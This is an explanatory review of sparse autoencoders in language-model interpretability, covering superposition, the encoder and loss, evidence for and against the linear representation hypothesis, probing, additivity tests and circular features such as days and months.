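# Strengths and weaknesses of sparse autoencoders: interpretability, scalability and the linear combination of concepts

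## What a sparse autoencoder does and what is claimed for it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The larger model holds a long list of numbers at each stage of its processing. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence, although the autoencoder learns them without labelled examples. This has made the method popular in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by breaking it into understandable parts. Researchers still dispute how well the directions describe the larger model.

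### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation and passes it to the next layer. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, each activation has 1,024 entries. Later layers get all their information about a token and its context from these activations.

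An activation can be read one entry at a time, and in many layers each entry is the output of one neuron. If every neuron had a single meaning, this would be a slow but mostly straightforward way to interpret a network. Some neurons do have a single meaning, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties, so knowing that it is active reveals very little about the text. A unit that responds to one property is called monosemantic.

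Elhage and colleagues offered the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. A feature, in this context, is a property of the input that the model itself represents. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because the features' directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere with each other, so when one feature is present, the others look slightly present too.

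Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to inspect. Their synthetic data had five features, each zero on some share of the inputs. The network compressed the five values into two numbers and then reconstructed them, with a ReLU at the output (a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear network, without the ReLU, never stored more features than it had dimensions. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

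The word "feature" is also hard to define. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. The paper was written with the third in mind and concedes that it is slightly circular. This difficulty means there is no agreed list of a model's features, so nobody can check directly whether a method has found them.

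Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a counterexample. If two features are stored on perpendicular directions and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another counterexample, in which a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. The same group had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons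 were still polysemantic. They then stopped trying to build models with single-meaning neurons and began decomposing trained models instead.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation x in the following form:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, or in short x ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and each zᵢ is a non-negative number that gives the amount of that direction in x. The number of directions m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x, but for any one activation nearly all the zᵢ are zero. One unit of the autoencoder, with its strength zᵢ and its direction dᵢ, is called a latent. Researchers, including Bricken and colleagues, often call it a "feature" too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) more carefully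 separates the unknown "network features" from the "dictionary features" that its method learns. It is an open question whether latents match features, so the two need different names.

The equation generally has no unique solution because there are more unknown strengths than entries in x. Sparsity makes it tractable. The same problem arises in compressed sensing, which recovers a long vector from a few measurements if most of the vector's entries are zero.

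The encoder computes the strengths. It subtracts b from the activation and takes the dot product of the result with one encoder direction per latent. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; it is large when they point the same way.) It then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. With the encoder directions as the rows of a matrix W, and the biases in a vector c:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

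A negative bias works as a threshold, so that a weak match gives a strength of exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its strength, adds them all up and adds b again. The result is the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the biases to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

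The squared error on the left is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The sum on the right, the L1 penalty, is small when few of the strengths are nonzero and those are low. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. (Later designs enforce sparsity by other means.) The directions need a fixed length because otherwise doubling dᵢ and halving zᵢ would halve its contribution to the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The loss uses neither labels nor the larger model's output.

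Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions in the encoder and the decoder, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. They trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

Exact sparse recovery is computationally intractable in general, and some iterative algorithms approximate it better than this kind of encoder, which has only one matrix and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these algorithms but preferred the autoencoder because it scales to very large datasets and is about as powerful as a layer of the model itself. A stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the model cannot access.

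Three numbers describe a trained autoencoder. Its width is the number of latents, m. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than answering x̄ every time. To give a sense of scale, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of width 73,728 on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with L0 set between 80 and 320. Even at the upper end, fewer than one latent in two hundred is active on a typical token.

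### Three directions in a plane

A two-dimensional example shows how the encoder works and how it fails. In this example, a model represents three features with the unit vectors a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). These are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. An autoencoder has learned exactly these directions for both its encoder and its decoder, and all its biases are zero.

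| Activation x | Dot products with a₁, a₂, a₃ | Strengths after the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2a₁ (exact) |
| a₁ + a₂ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | half of x |
| a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 (all three features lost) |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the code is exact. When two are present, the right latents fire at half strength. The dot product with a₁ is 1 from a₁ itself plus −1/2 from a₂, and the ReLU leaves the resulting 1/2 unchanged. Doubling the encoder's output would correct this case but make the one-feature case wrong. When all three are present, the activation is the zero vector, the same as when none are, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell the two apart. Rearranging the directions would not help much, because by a bound they review, no three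 unit vectors in a plane can have a smaller total squared overlap than these.

So accuracy depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present half the time, the share is 57 per cent. Shi and colleagues calculate the effect on accuracy in a smaller case, where two on-off features are stored on a single line in opposite directions. If each is present with probability p, a ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99 per cent at p = 0.01 and zero at p = 1/2. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

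In the plane, the loss can also be lower for a dictionary with an entry that represents two features occurring together, rather than any single feature of the model. The vector a₁ + a₂ equals −a₃. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and the autoencoder has a fourth latent with the direction −a₃. If the encoder doubles each dot product and subtracts 1, the fourth latent alone, at strength 1, reconstructs a₁ + a₂ perfectly, with a penalty of λ. The true code, with a₁ and a₂ both at strength 1, has a penalty of 2λ.

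### From sparse coding to language models

Describing data with a few elements from a large dictionary is an older idea than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s, in work on vision and the statistics of natural images. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to expect that such a dictionary might exist inside a network and named dictionary learning as one way to find it. Lee Sharkey and colleagues then tried using an autoencoder to learn the dictionary, and described the work in an interim report. In the autumn of 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, published results on real language models within weeks of each other. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton,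 Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

One of three claims from this early work is that latents are interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their latents scored better than neurons and directions from standard statistical decompositions on an automated test of whether a written description predicts when a latent fires. The best illustration is probably the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in their data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which its strength exceeds 5. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and no single neuron served the same function. Bricken and colleagues said they had picked this latent because it was easy to check.

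Another claim is that the method scales. Cunningham and colleagues called it "a scalable, unsupervised method", meaning that more computing power allows a larger dictionary and that no human labels are needed. The remaining claim, that a model's features combine linearly, is more a premise than a finding. Elhage and colleagues split it into two parts, that activations decompose into features that can be understood independently and that each feature corresponds to a direction, so that several features at once give a weighted sum of directions. This premise is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form covers all features, and its weak form covers only some.

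### Why one success does not establish another

A sparse autoencoder outputs a weighted sum of directions for any input, so a good reconstruction shows that such a sum can approximate the model's activations, but does not show whether the model builds them that way. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, that a particular learned dictionary is not guaranteed to recover the model's features even if they are linear and in superposition. A method can also run on a very large model and reconstruct its activations well without producing meaningful latents.

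Lamsiyah and colleagues propose distinguishing four outcomes. Recoverability is whether the method finds the true underlying structure, where someone can specify it. Semantic interpretability is whether a description of a latent correctly predicts when it fires or what it does. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether an explanation in terms of latents identifies computations that the original model performs. Behavioural utility is success at a stated task. These outcomes can occur together, but their definitions give no reason to expect that, and experiments have already found cases where some occur without others.

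In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that made them up. The researchers built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, some common and some very rare, with about 20 active at a time. They set the autoencoders' width and L0 to the true values, which no one can do with a real model. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Explained variance therefore did not show how many directions a design had recovered. The failure is not inevitable, because the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent when every direction was equally common, though the others still recovered almost none.

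Interpretability scores raise a similar doubt. On real language models, the same group compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some weights held at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. A high score on that test is therefore poor evidence that training found the model's own features.

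How useful a latent is depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of latents that track a text's language. One research group removes such latents from text representations to improve search across languages, where a document's language is a distraction. Another strengthens them to make a model answer in a chosen language. Either method can succeed without establishing how the model itself handles language.

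Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish, since even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a small example, following an argument that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues made in 2024. A model's activation has three entries, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and the output 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. In normal operation the second entry is always zero, so the output depends only on the third. The first entry differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. If the component of A's activation along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is copied into B's, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output changes from 0 to 1, the same as A's. This result is misleading evidence that the direction carries the model's decision, because the copied component came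 from the first entry, which doesn't affect the output, and changed the output through the second, which is normally zero. The third entry, which normally determines the output, stayed at zero throughout the edit.

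## Evidence that concepts are directions that add up

For an autoencoder's sparse sums to describe how a model works, and not just fit its activations, three claims about the model's own features must be true: each feature has a direction, the directions add when several features are present, and only a few features are present at once. Researchers often use "linear" for all three, but evidence for one claim may not support the others. A model could have one direction for French text and another for questions, yet represent a French question by something other than their sum. It could also add its features exactly but have thousands of them active on every token, in which case a sparse code would be the wrong description.

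Most of the published evidence concerns directions. A few recent experiments test addition, while the case for sparsity rests mainly on theory and intuition.

### Forms of the hypothesis

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found it in 2 new papers from 2022 and 447 from 2025. These papers use the phrase in different senses, some of which are much easier to test than others.

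| Form | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every feature the network uses is a direction | One feature that is not a direction |
| Weak | Some features are directions | In practice, nothing |
| Causal | For a concept defined by pairs such as "king" and "queen", the differences lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe measures the concept, and adding a vector changes it | A concept whose pairs fail any of these |
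| Local | A linear map can read one named feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset, to a stated accuracy | The best linear map falls short of that accuracy |

The strong form already has apparent counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form claims only that some features are directions, so no number of counterexamples can refute it. It is also little help in predicting whether a new feature, or a feature in a new model, will be a direction. For example, finding a direction for sentiment is no reason to expect one for sarcasm. Sparse autoencoders depend on an intermediate claim that enough of the important features are directions to make the dictionary useful, though nobody has specified how many that is.

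Lee and colleagues propose the local form as a replacement. They also ask authors to state whether they claim that a linear map can read the feature from the activation or that the model's later layers use it. A probe, which is a linear classifier or regression fitted to labelled activations, can support only the first claim. Showing that later layers use the feature requires an intervention that changes the activation and produces the matching change in the output.

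### Analogies, board positions and facts

The oldest evidence comes from models that gave each word one fixed vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Researchers test this regularity by completing analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to …". They compute b − a + c and pick the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one such test, but below 30 per cent on BATS, a larger benchmark that Anna Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016.

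An analogy tests whether concepts add up as well as whether they are directions. If each word's vector is a part for rank plus a part for gender, the vectors of the four words form a parallelogram, and the arithmetic works. The high score on the first test did not carry over to other relations. The low score on BATS suggests that for many relations the difference between the paired words' vectors varies from pair to pair.

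How researchers define a feature can also affect how well a linear probe detects it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small language model trained on move sequences from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. They fitted linear probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. Probes that distinguished black discs from white reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99 per cent in a middle layer.

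Simple algebra shows how both results can hold at once. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black exactly when the product st is +1. Suppose the model stores s and t along two directions. A linear probe can then compute any weighted sum of s and t, but the best approximation to st of this form is zero for all four combinations of s and t. So a linear probe for the disc's colour fails even though the activation fully determines that colour.

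A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong feature. That explanation is reasonable here because the better definition of the feature led to a prediction that was 99 per cent accurate. Without such a prediction, researchers could explain away any failed probe by redefining the feature, which would make the weak form impossible to refute.

In 2024 Evan Hernandez and colleagues made a more systematic comparison using factual relations such as "largest city of a country". They tested whether a simple map could replace the model's own computation. The map is o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the vector for the subject ("France") at a middle layer and o is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. The matrix W comes from the derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over a few examples. This approximation worked for over 80 per cent of the entities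 in the largest-city relation but for under 30 per cent in one that links stars to constellations.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that frequency in the training data largely distinguishes the two kinds of relation. For 25 relations, they counted how often the subjects and objects occur together in the training text of three open models. They then scored each map by how often an edit based on it could switch the model's answer to that of another example, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. The score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, against 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency. The score averaged above 0.9 once the average number of co-occurrences passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations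 that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps then.

The method found no good map for rarer relations, such as the one between companies and their chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues had observed that models learn that relation well, so a model can learn a fact without storing it in a form this method detects. The thresholds are not strict, since some relations have good maps at lower counts. The evidence is also correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with the counts changed. If the pattern does extend beyond facts, the linear picture is least reliable for rare concepts. Autoencoders also mostly missed the rare directions in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues.

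A good linear map does not give the relation a single direction, because the matrix W can stretch and mix every direction in s. The relation becomes a fixed offset, as in the word analogies, only if W leaves s unchanged.

### The causal inner product

In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave a precise geometric description of the causal form. They worked at the last layer of a language model, where the probability of the next token y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Here λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the token. A concept such as gender is then both a difference between token vectors, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), and a vector that one can add to λ(x) to make "queen" more likely relative to "king". Park and colleagues wanted a way to compare these two vectors.

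Ordinary angles won't do, because the model's output does not fix them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact statement of the problem. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, and replace the vectors as follows:

γ(y) → A(γ(y) − γ₀), λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

The matrices cancel in the dot product, which changes only by λ(x)·γ₀. That amount is the same for every token, so it drops out when the model turns scores into probabilities, and the predictions stay the same. The angles between concept directions can still change. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

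*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two sets of vectors count as the same whenever an invertible matrix links them, we can still talk about directions and sums, but "perpendicular" has no meaning until someone chooses an inner product (a rule for computing dot products, and so angles).

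Park and colleagues chose an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. They proved that under this causal inner product, the three parts of the causal form (the shared subspace, the probe and the added vector) correspond to one another. Adding a concept's vector should then change that concept without changing those causally separable from it. In LLaMA-2 7B, they found directions for concepts including gender, translation from English to French and the step from a country to its capital, but did not find one for the relation of a part to its whole.

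The near-perpendicular directions they reported are weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular anyway. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 1/√d in size, which is about 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096 dimensions. Satvik Golechha and a colleague raised this objection in 2024. Golechha and colleagues also showed that whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even where the concepts are not causally separable. The better evidence in the original work is that different word pairs share a direction, and that adding this direction changes the intended concept.

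The theory also applies only to the last layer. It requires the model's scores to be dot products of λ(x) with token vectors, but an earlier activation must still pass through several non-linear layers. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. A researcher who trains an autoencoder on a middle layer therefore cannot cite the theorem in support.

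### What a successful probe shows

Many of the directions reported in middle layers come from probes, but a probe may find a property that the model never uses. Shi and colleagues point out that networks with random, untrained weights already make many properties of the input linearly readable.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. With enough random non-linear functions of an input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of that input, and the probe can learn the weights. In their simulation, they passed two hidden numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small untrained network. Once the network's width reached about 100, a probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly.

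A reverse regression can distinguish trained from untrained networks. A normal probe predicts the factors from the activation, while the reverse test predicts the activation from the factors and measures the share of the activation's variance that they explain. At a width of 1,024, a network trained to report the two numbers scored 0.99 on the reverse test with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it, although the normal probe was perfect in both cases. The untrained network scored about 0.2.

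They then tested DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, on computer-drawn scenes in which they knew the exact position of every person and animal. A probe predicted the positions from the model's activations with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.88. In reverse, the positions explained only 0.18 of the variance in the activations. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.02 in reverse, even though its normal probe reached up to 0.66 after they tuned the regression. Comparing only the normal probes would therefore greatly understate the effect of training. The directions also partly carried over to a second drawing style, where the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

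Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation". The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, at least for vision models, the only trained models they tested. An untrained network with the same architecture is an easy control to run, and probing results are hard to interpret without it.

Their reverse test should be interpreted carefully for sparse autoencoders, though, because it measures whether a few chosen factors account for most of the activation. If a model stored 1,000 independent features of equal size, each with its own direction, any twelve of them would explain only about 1 per cent of the variance and would score close to zero. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the test undervalues sparse and superposed features. A low score therefore rules out the claim that the model is organised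 mainly around the chosen factors, but autoencoders rely on a weaker claim.

Because of superposition, a successful readout is not necessary for directions to add up. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the directions added exactly, but the readout failed for two features at once.

### Do the directions add?

A probe for one concept says nothing about what happens when two concepts meet. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested this with words that can belong to two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged a model's activations for each word in each class and split the averages into four parts:

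M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what a word keeps as both noun and verb, β is what all nouns or all verbs share, and the interaction γ is the remainder. If the two concepts add, γ is zero and the vector from noun to verb is the same for every word, as in the parallelogram of the word analogies.

They split the set of sentences in half and counted only what was consistent across both halves, to remove noise from the surrounding sentences. They ran the test on six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 78 words to compare nouns with verbs and 49 nouns to compare subjects with objects. The table gives each part's share of the differences among the averages in the deeper layers.

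| Contrast | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

Adding the word and class parts is a good first approximation here, and the two parts are almost perpendicular. But for nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the shared class part, so most of what changes when "walk" becomes a verb is specific to "walk". The interaction is also more than noise. After the researchers removed the word part and the shared class direction from the largest Pythia model, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

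The interaction was below 1 per cent at the input to the first layer, so most of it develops as the models process the context. Some of it may come from the architecture. When Houghton and colleagues trained small networks with ReLUs on an artificial language whose parts combined only by addition, 45 per cent of the networks still showed a detectable interaction, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median of 0.6 per cent in the widest networks.

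This refutes addition for a list of features that contains only words and classes. But if we add "walk as a verb" to the list, with γ as its direction, the sum is exact again. The same repair works for any table of averages, so addition is testable only if we fix the list of features in advance, or at least limit its length. Training a sparse autoencoder involves a version of this choice about which features to include, as with the fourth latent in the plane example.

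Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested the latents of trained autoencoders. A decoder adds its directions by construction, so they asked whether the effects on the model's output add as well. For each prompt they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and subtracted the contributions of a random subset from the activation. They left everything else in place, including the part the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Then they let the model finish its computation and recorded a number, such as the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong form of a verb. If S is the set of latents they kept, the additive prediction is:

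output(S) ≈ c + the sum of θᵢ over the latents i in S

For each prompt, they tried 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. They fitted c and the sixteen θᵢ on 256 of those and measured how much of the variation in the other 128 the formula did not explain.

Suppose two latents are redundant, so that the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if both are absent. The outputs for the four combinations of present and absent are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the best additive formula leaves a third of their variance unexplained. If the output is instead 1 only when exactly one latent is present, the best additive formula explains none of the variance.

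Across three models and six tasks, the typical unexplained share at one fairly late layer per model was between about 2 and 8 per cent, which is close to additive. At the earliest layers tested, it was mostly between 11 and 32 per cent, probably partly because an edit to an early layer passes through more non-linear steps before it reaches the output. In Llama-3.1 8B, however, the share for a simple copying task rose to 26 per cent near the end of the network.

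These low figures could arise even if the latents were not special, because any smooth function is nearly linear for small changes. The response did become more additive in eight of nine cases when the researchers removed only half of each contribution. They controlled for this by mixing the 16 contributions into 16 other vectors that span the same space and have the same total. The mixing also leaves the overall spread of the edits unchanged. The original latents gave a more additive response than the mixed vectors in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the size of the gap varied. In Mistral-7B, the latents left 2.2 per cent unexplained for subject–verb agreement, against 12.0 per cent for the mixed vectors, but the gap for comparing numbers was negligible, at 6.5 against 6.6 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that autoencoders find units whose effects combine more simply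 than those of arbitrary directions, though it does not show that they are the simplest such units.

The additive formula made much worse predictions when Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. It left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and adding a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39 per cent. Pair terms also improved predictions of which subsets had the larger effect in all 18 single-layer settings, where the additive formula had left much less variation unexplained.

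### How many features fit, and how few must be active

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many features a layer can hold in superposition. They separated two ideas that most earlier work had treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum, Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation gives zᵢ to within some error ε.

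Suppose there are m features, each with a value between −1 and 1, and at most k can be active at once. We want to find how many dimensions d the activation needs.

| Readout | Dimensions needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any algorithm, including non-linear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing. The second is new, and the proof that k² log m dimensions are enough is short. Give each feature a random direction with entries ±1/√d, and use the same vector as its probe. When the probe reads feature i, every other active feature j adds an error of at most |aᵢ·aⱼ|. If all these dot products are below ε/k, then k active features cannot add up to an error of more than ε. For a single pair, the chance that the dot product exceeds ε/k is at most 2exp(−dε²/2k²).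 There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair fails is below one half once

d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln 2)

Random directions then succeed more often than not, so a suitable set exists. The number of dimensions required grows slowly with the total number of features but quickly with the number active at once. With a million features, ten active at a time and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 22,700 dimensions. A billion features would need only about 33,700, but doubling the number of active features to twenty raises the requirement for a million features to about 90,600.

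These figures guarantee a correct readout for every combination, including those where all the interference has the same sign. Typical errors are much smaller. If the signs are random and the active features all have strength 1, the interference on one probe is around √(k/d). With 80 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that is about 0.19, which is small enough to tell whether a feature is present but too large to measure its strength well.

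The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features and for probes that add a bias and an activation function. The standard autoencoder's encoder computes each latent with such a probe, so the ReLU does not greatly increase the number of features the encoder can read. A slower, non-linear algorithm could in principle recover features packed too tightly for the encoder.

Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's "direction" can mean either the vector that represents it or the probe that reads it out. Suppose a model represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads out "cat" perfectly because its dot product with "happy" is zero, and (0, 1) reads out "happy". Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. In extreme constructions, a feature's probe and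 representation vector are almost at right angles. They must nearly coincide if all the vectors have lengths close to one and the readout is accurate. This distinction is a reason to let an autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions differ, as Bricken and colleagues did.

The evidence so far concerns what a network could do. Shi and colleagues discuss a study that found signs of superposition in the neurons of trained language models but did not try to show that the models held more features than neurons. Whether that many features can be recovered from such models remains untested.

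Sparsity is also unverified. Garg and colleagues assume it, on the intuition that any piece of text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts. Their lower bound supports it indirectly. If a model has vastly more features than dimensions, and linear probes can read all of them in every combination, then k cannot be much larger than the square root of d. But this argument depends on the same unverified count of features. The L0 of a trained autoencoder does not measure the model's sparsity, because researchers set L0 themselves, directly or through the penalty λ, and nothing in training identifies one value as the number of features the model has active.

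## Concepts that occupy circles, curves and subspaces

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several features as exceptions to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, including the circle of weekdays. Most are circles or curves that take up two or more dimensions, and in one case a vector's length carries the information. Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction, so the autoencoder has to divide a curved feature among several latents.

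### Days and months on circles

Two unrelated features also span a plane, so the claim that one feature is two-dimensional needs a strict definition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test because they vary independently, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each would fail because the breeds never occur together. A circle passes because its two coordinates depend on each other and are both nonzero almost everywhere. For example, if one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8.

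Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, three groups arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method was too weak to find them.

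They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did better on months. In the activation for "Monday", the researchers moved the point in the circle's plane to another day's position and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane from the autoencoder's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the prompts. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the intended answer outscored the original by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and 2.58 with the fitted one.

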